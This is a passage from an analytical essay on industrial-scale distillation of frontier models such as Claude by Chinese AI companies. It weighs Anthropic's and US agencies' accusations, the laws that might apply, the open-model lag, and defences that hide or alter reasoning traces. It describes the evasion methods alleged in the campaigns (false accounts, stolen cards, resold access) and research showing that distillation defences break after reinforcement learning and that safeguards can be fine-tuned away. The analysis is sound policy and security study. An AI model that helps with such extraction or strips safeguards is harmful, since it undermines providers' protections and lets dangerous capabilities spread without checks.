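The Chinese companies' customers have the strongest grievance, because the forwarded requests carried confidential material. Anthropic says the requests included working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from a user it believes to be affiliated with the Chinese military. It also says Xiaomi replayed its users' sessions through Claude to make training data, exposing personal details of hundreds of people. Anthropic thinks these practices probably broke privacy laws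 as well as the companies' own terms.

### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account data, infrastructure and, in some cases, matching observations from other companies. It also says data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. A provider would be expected to have this kind of evidence, but outsiders can't examine it.

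A provider can see what someone asked its model, but usually not what they did with the answer. Anthropic may have seen more than usual, because some of the companies allegedly used Claude to build their distillation systems. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation pipeline and monitor training runs. Some of its other conclusions are more speculative. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, and infers that it did so to collect conversations, partly because the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It says only that Xiaomi "may have" launched a free trial to gather material for distillation.

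Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. The companies it accuses are competitors, and it used the February findings to argue for US controls on chip exports, a policy it already supported. The findings may still be accurate, and their detail makes them more credible, since a specific claim about a named company is easier to rebut than a vague one.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI supported the accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Anthropic's September report names the same companies except StepFun, and also names Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies say that the companies in their advisory took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT,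 Gemini and Grok models, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

The section on DeepSeek has a problem with dates. The agencies list twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Eight of the twelve teachers came out later:

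- Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5
- previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- Grok 4
- GPT-5

The original R1 cannot have been trained on outputs from any of these models. Three of them, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, were released in August and September 2025, which is also after the period the agencies gave.

The most likely explanation is that the agencies used "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released new versions of V3 until that December, so Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to a late V3, but not to any version of R1. Of the teachers on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" existed when R1 first appeared. The list is therefore consistent with OpenAI's original complaint but adds little to it.

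The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, among the models that Moonshot distilled. Training on its output isn't misappropriation in the way that evading a ban on Claude would be. The agencies may have listed every US model they found in Moonshot's data, in which case the length of the list is a poor guide to the extent of wrongdoing.

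The agencies also give no figures to support their claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' work. Testing it would require knowing how much of each model's ability came from distilled data and how much from pretraining and reinforcement learning, which can't be determined from counts of exchanges.

### Which laws might apply

Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's February accusation as a claim that the Chinese companies had "violated corporate law". Anthropic's allegation was narrower, that they had violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. Breaking a company's terms is usually a matter of contract, and whether it also breaks a law depends on the circumstances. In the abstract of *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, Jyh-An Lee, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, treats distillation as a general-purpose technique and asks when it might amount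 to breach of contract, copyright infringement or misappropriation of trade secrets. The answer depends largely on how the student's developer got access to the teacher.

A provider's most direct legal route is a contract claim. Anyone who opens an account accepts the provider's terms, so a provider that can link the account to a competing model has a plausible case. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Vicuna's developers trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, and SenseTime, according to Anthropic, bought transcripts from data vendors. In both cases someone else had made the agreement with the provider. People who later download the student model's weights are one step further removed from that agreement.

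American copyright law may also limit such terms. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit in which X, formerly Twitter, relied on its terms to stop the data company Bright Data from copying public posts. The judge held that X could not use state contract law to create a private copyright system over material that belonged to its users. A distiller could make a similar argument about text in which the provider has no copyright. But the argument might fail because Claude's answers go to a particular customer, whereas the posts in that case were public.

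Copyright gives the provider little protection. US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. Much of a model's output therefore probably has no copyright. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights it has in the output to the customer. Chinese law could be even less favourable to the provider. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image and gave it to the person who had written the prompts. If courts applied that reasoning to text, the distiller might own the copyright in the training data.

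A trade secret claim is more promising, at least for reasoning traces. A trade secret must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Answers that a provider sells to any customer are hard to call secret, but the full reasoning behind them is a better candidate if the provider withholds it, as Anthropic does.

The claimant must also show that the other side used improper means. US trade secret law allows reverse engineering, meaning studying a product to learn how it works, and a distiller could describe its activity that way. But the law counts misrepresentation as improper, which is why the false accounts matter. A useful precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 appeals court decision. Anyone could get an insurance quote from Compulife's website, but the defendants had used a program to collect millions of them. The court held that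 the public availability of individual quotes did not settle whether taking so many was improper.

Even a strong claim may be hard to enforce. A US court needs jurisdiction over the defendant, and a company with no American assets can ignore the judgment unless a Chinese court agrees to enforce it. Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York, is more exposed than a start-up such as Moonshot. A lawsuit might also force the provider to disclose how it detects distillation. In its two descriptions of its response, Anthropic mentions blocking requests, banning accounts and sharing intelligence, but no lawsuit. Those measures are faster than going to court and work against people whose real names Anthropic doesn't know.

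### The providers' own training data

Many people have little sympathy for this complaint because the companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. They argue that if a company may learn from millions of books without permission, it has no good reason to forbid others to learn from its model. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI over such training in 2023. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

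The providers can reply that distillation is legally different from the training in the authors' case. Before the settlement, which concerned pirated copies, the judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law for certain kinds of copying. He found the training highly transformative because it turned books into something that served a different purpose. A distiller, by contrast, often uses one chatbot's answers to build another chatbot, and may have lied to get them.

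In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross had used summaries of court decisions from Thomson Reuters's legal database to train a rival search tool. A federal judge in Delaware rejected its fair use defence in February 2025, largely because the tool competed with the source of the material, and Ross appealed. Thomson Reuters held a copyright in the summaries because its editors had written them. A company suing over a chatbot's output may be unable to show that it holds a copyright in that output, in which case the court would not need to consider fair use.

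The distinction is also not clear-cut. Newspapers argue that chatbots compete with them too, and many websites have terms that forbid automated copying, much as OpenAI's terms forbid distillation. A provider that wants courts to enforce its own terms strictly will find it awkward to argue that it could ignore everyone else's. Using stolen payment cards and false identities, which Anthropic alleges, is wrong whatever one thinks of the providers' training data, and objecting to it doesn't require any special right to control what other models learn.

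## How distillation affects the lead of closed models

Providers object to distillation mainly because they think it helps competitors catch up. How much it matters depends partly on how long the lead is to begin with. For a given level of capability s, the lead time is

L(s) = t_open(s) − t_closed(s)

where t_closed(s) is the date on which a closed model first reached that level, and t_open(s) is the date on which an open-weight model did.

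### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, and by 8 points on the index. Tech Jack Solutions gives a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points for that gap. Epoch AI had earlier measured a gap of three months and 7 points, so the gap may not have widened.

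Four months is probably an underestimate. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. The scores are also uncertain, with intervals of 148 to 159 for K2.6 and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

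Other measurements of the lead vary widely. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for two narrower skills, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time since a closed model first matched an open model's score on a different index.

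| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, general index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models, general index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
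| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

A developer can tune a model to a public benchmark or train it on questions that resemble the test, and distillation makes such questions easy to produce. Private benchmarks are therefore probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

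All these figures cover only performance levels that open models have already reached. In yaroslavvb's data, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a closed model from a few months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could yet say how long an open model would take to reach that score. The figures also exclude models that closed companies have built but not released, so Tech Jack Solutions says the real lag may exceed four months. The gap between open and closed models also isn't the same as the gap between China and the United States, since China's Alibaba sells some of its strongest Qwen models only through an API.

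### What a teacher saves the follower

Much of the work of building a model is searching for the right data, tasks and training methods. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that a strong teacher model turns part of that search into a cheaper learning problem. A developer using this approach still needs a good base model, computing power and access to the teacher.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways for a company with less computing power to stay competitive. It can improve algorithms and data faster than the leaders, copy their innovations, or use their models, for example to generate training data. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them. The other two mainly help it catch up, and only if they help it much more than they help the leaders. Distillation seems to meet that condition, because the leaders have no stronger competitor's model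 to distill. However, they also distill their own unreleased models, which reduces the follower's advantage.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distilled data helps mostly in supervised fine-tuning and the stage just before it, where it gives the model its first reasoning habits. It is most useful when a company moves into a field where the American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics. A dataset for this stage has around a million prompts with good answers, and finding the prompts is often the hardest part. The developer then has to filter the data, generate more, and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning.

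An open model trained only by distillation tends to stay behind the closed models. Its developer can't start collecting a teacher's answers until the teacher is available, and by the time the student is trained and released, the teacher's developer may have a better model. The student also learns imperfectly, as the earlier experiments on imitation showed.

Reinforcement learning can improve a distilled model further. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same mathematics questions using distillation, reinforcement learning, or both in sequence. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. DeepSeek had found that distillation alone beat reinforcement learning alone when it trained Qwen2.5-32B, but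 its teacher, R1, was far larger than the 14-billion-parameter model that was the main teacher in this study.

Javaheri and colleagues also measured pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning improved first-attempt success more, while distillation did more to raise the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. That explains why distillation followed by reinforcement learning works. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets 64 attempts during reinforcement learning, there is only a 6% chance that any succeeds, so there is usually nothing to reward. If distillation first raises its success rate to one in 50, that chance rises to 73%, and reinforcement learning can then make the successful approach more common. The teacher's quality still matters, though. When Javaheri and colleagues altered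 a teacher's answers so heavily that its accuracy collapsed, its student still trailed the other students after reinforcement learning.

### The case for a large effect

In its February 2026 post, Anthropic argues that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on distilling American models. It says distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. The US agencies behind the September advisory also claim that distillation greatly shortened development times.

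Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign to distill Claude before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This shows how quickly a follower can start collecting data from a new model, but not how much the data improved MiniMax's own model.

The scale of the collection also suggests a real benefit, since a company is unlikely to run thousands of false accounts for data it doesn't need. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert's response in Interconnects to Anthropic's February post, estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset. Lambert accepts that this much data could meaningfully improve a model. By September,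 Anthropic was reporting over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone.

But heavy use of Claude doesn't have to mean that its outputs contained something the student models couldn't have got elsewhere. Lambert points out that a Chinese company short of chips can get more computing power by paying for a foreign API, which is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. Some of the traffic may have been routine data processing that several models could have done.

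### The case for a smaller one

Lambert doesn't think distillation is a crucial factor in these companies' results, or that anyone can easily convert it into months of lead time. The main reason is that reinforcement learning requires the student model to generate its own attempts, which a competitor's answers can't replace. Generating them uses most of the compute. As developers spend more on this stage, the share of performance that comes from distilled data falls.

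According to Lambert, a smaller, unexpected model is often a better teacher than the strongest ones, which the leading open projects have struggled to work into their training recipes. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that data from the best models gives a student a very good start in reasoning, but denies that it is the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to closed models would set these labs back temporarily, and would hurt independent start-ups most and large companies with their own data less.

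Newer evidence has weakened part of Lambert's argument. In February he called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, which was reasonable for that number. Anthropic later counted over 12.1 million in two weeks of July, although some of those were forwarded customer requests.

Kimi K3 is a good test of the two positions. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. Lambert argues that Claude Fable 5, which appeared only weeks before K3, probably came too late to be used in training it. That seems right, but Moonshot could still have used older Claude models. Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges by Moonshot from May to July, the last months of K3's development.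 However, Moonshot still had to pretrain a model of that size, which fine-tuning data from Claude couldn't replace.

Epoch's data allow another rough comparison. In summer 2025, Alibaba and OpenAI released open-weight models that took almost the same amount of computation to train.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training computation (operations) | Index score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
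| Qwen3-235B (July version) | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 | 142–153 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 | 135–148 |

OpenAI could use its own closed models as teachers without restriction, but its open model still scored lower. The intervals overlap, and OpenAI may have cared more about making the model cheap to run than about its score. Still, access to an excellent teacher wasn't enough to put the model ahead.

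### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's apparently low costs became part of this argument in January 2025, when many commentators took $5.6 million to be the cost of matching OpenAI. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million hours it had used on Nvidia H800 processors by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It stated that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the processors. DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training that produced R1 at $294,000.

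Distillation from OpenAI can't explain much of V3's low training cost, though some critics suspected it did. Pretraining took about 96% of the processor hours. The fine-tuning stages, where developers normally use a teacher's answers, took only 5,000 hours, worth $10,000. V3 was cheap to pretrain largely because of engineering advances that DeepSeek published. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and does much of its arithmetic at low precision.

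A teacher model could still have saved DeepSeek money on experiments, because good synthetic data can replace months of them. DeepSeek left experiments out of its $5.6 million total, so that figure is a plausible cost for one training run but a poor estimate of the cost of catching up, with or without a teacher.

### Can providers protect the lead by hiding reasoning?

Closed providers have concentrated their defences on reasoning traces, which they encrypt or replace with summaries. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. This figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

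Anthropic also tested how much the traces help in training student models, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Students trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, while students trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The difference of 43 problems is too large to be due to chance.

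Judging how well summaries protect Claude also requires the student's score before training, which is missing from Xu's account. If the student started at 70%, it learned very little from the summaries, and withholding the full traces removed most of the benefit. If it started at 50%, the summaries alone produced more than 70% of the gain.

The training that follows distillation also matters. Javaheri and colleagues tested students of 3 billion parameters on mathematics, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. After reinforcement learning, students that had learned from what the summaries and answers reveal did about as well as students that had learned from the full traces. OpenAI got a different result, which O'Shei (2026) describes in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. In its tests on coding and defensive security, students trained on exact traces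 stayed ahead of those trained on summaries even after light reinforcement learning. More training might have closed that gap, or full traces might be more useful for long, complicated tasks. Nobody has published an experiment with a large student and a full course of reinforcement learning, which would settle the question.

Providers could reveal even less of their models' working. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a small Qwen student scored 74.9% on grade-school mathematics after training on full traces, but 6.1% after training on bare final answers. However, training on bare answers had taught the student to answer without any working. Few customers would pay for a model that never explained its answers, either. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a proof and needs the same steps that would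 help a distiller.

Another approach is to alter the teacher's text so that it teaches badly. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) examined antidistillation sampling, which reduced a student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. They found that the method's success depended on how capable they assumed the attacker to be. When Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning, students trained on mildly altered text caught up with the others, so a provider would have made its own product worse for very little protection.

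The 90 to 99% reduction may also overstate the effect on student models, because extra data brings diminishing returns. If Anthropic's defences removed 99% of a campaign as large as Alibaba's, about 1.5 million exchanges would remain, more than the million prompts in Lambert's typical dataset. These might be less useful, but a distiller could also choose them more carefully.

Legitimate customers bear some of the costs. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on its newest models, developers who change earlier parts of a conversation can no longer retain Claude's reasoning from it. Those who did this for ordinary purposes, such as shortening a long history, have to rewrite their software or let the model continue without that reasoning, which can use many more tokens. Anthropic also charges for requests that its filter blocks, provided the filter wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate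 request in 1,000. A customer that sent a million legitimate requests could therefore pay for several hundred refusals. Anthropic says it also gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning they pay for, because it often shows the first sign that an autonomous agent is going wrong. Javaheri and colleagues prefer that providers look for patterns across many requests, since a single request seldom reveals its purpose. This is harder when a distiller spreads its traffic over thousands of accounts, and providers have mostly recognised distillation campaigns after they happened.

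### Safeguards and a short lead

Anthropic's other concern is that students acquire a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Many providers check requests and answers with separate filters, which a student can't inherit because they aren't part of the teacher's text. A student can learn refusals, since the text includes them. The ChatGPT imitators that Gudibande and colleagues trained became less toxic. But distillers often discard refusals as failed examples, as the WizardLM script did, and a student trained only on coding tasks learns little about when to refuse.

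Xu and colleagues noted in 2024 that research on distillation had paid little attention to trustworthiness. Anthropic now says that companies have released distilled models without adequate safeguards, and that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. Open-weight models built without distillation can also lose their safeguards, even if their developers tested them carefully, because anyone who downloads one can train it further to remove its refusals.

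Closed models' short lead limits what governments can achieve by regulating a few closed developers. If those companies restrict a dangerous cyber capability, an open-weight model will probably offer something similar in roughly four to seven months, judging by the measurements above. Defenders can use that time to fix some vulnerable software and prepare for attacks, but they can't rely on the restrictions indefinitely.

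The effect of proposals to slow the leaders down also depends on how much followers rely on distillation. If they rely on it heavily, delaying the release of the best closed models would delay them too, because they would have no new model to distill. If they rely mostly on their own research, they would use the time to catch up. Interconnected thinks they rely mostly on their own research, and expects restricted releases of models such as Mythos and Fable to change little. Anthropic, which thinks they rely heavily on distillation, also wants tighter controls on chip exports, arguing that a company needs advanced chips both to train its own models and to distill on a large scale. Lambert also thinks restricting chips would do far more than trying to stop distillation, which he considers almost impossible while the best models remain available through an API.
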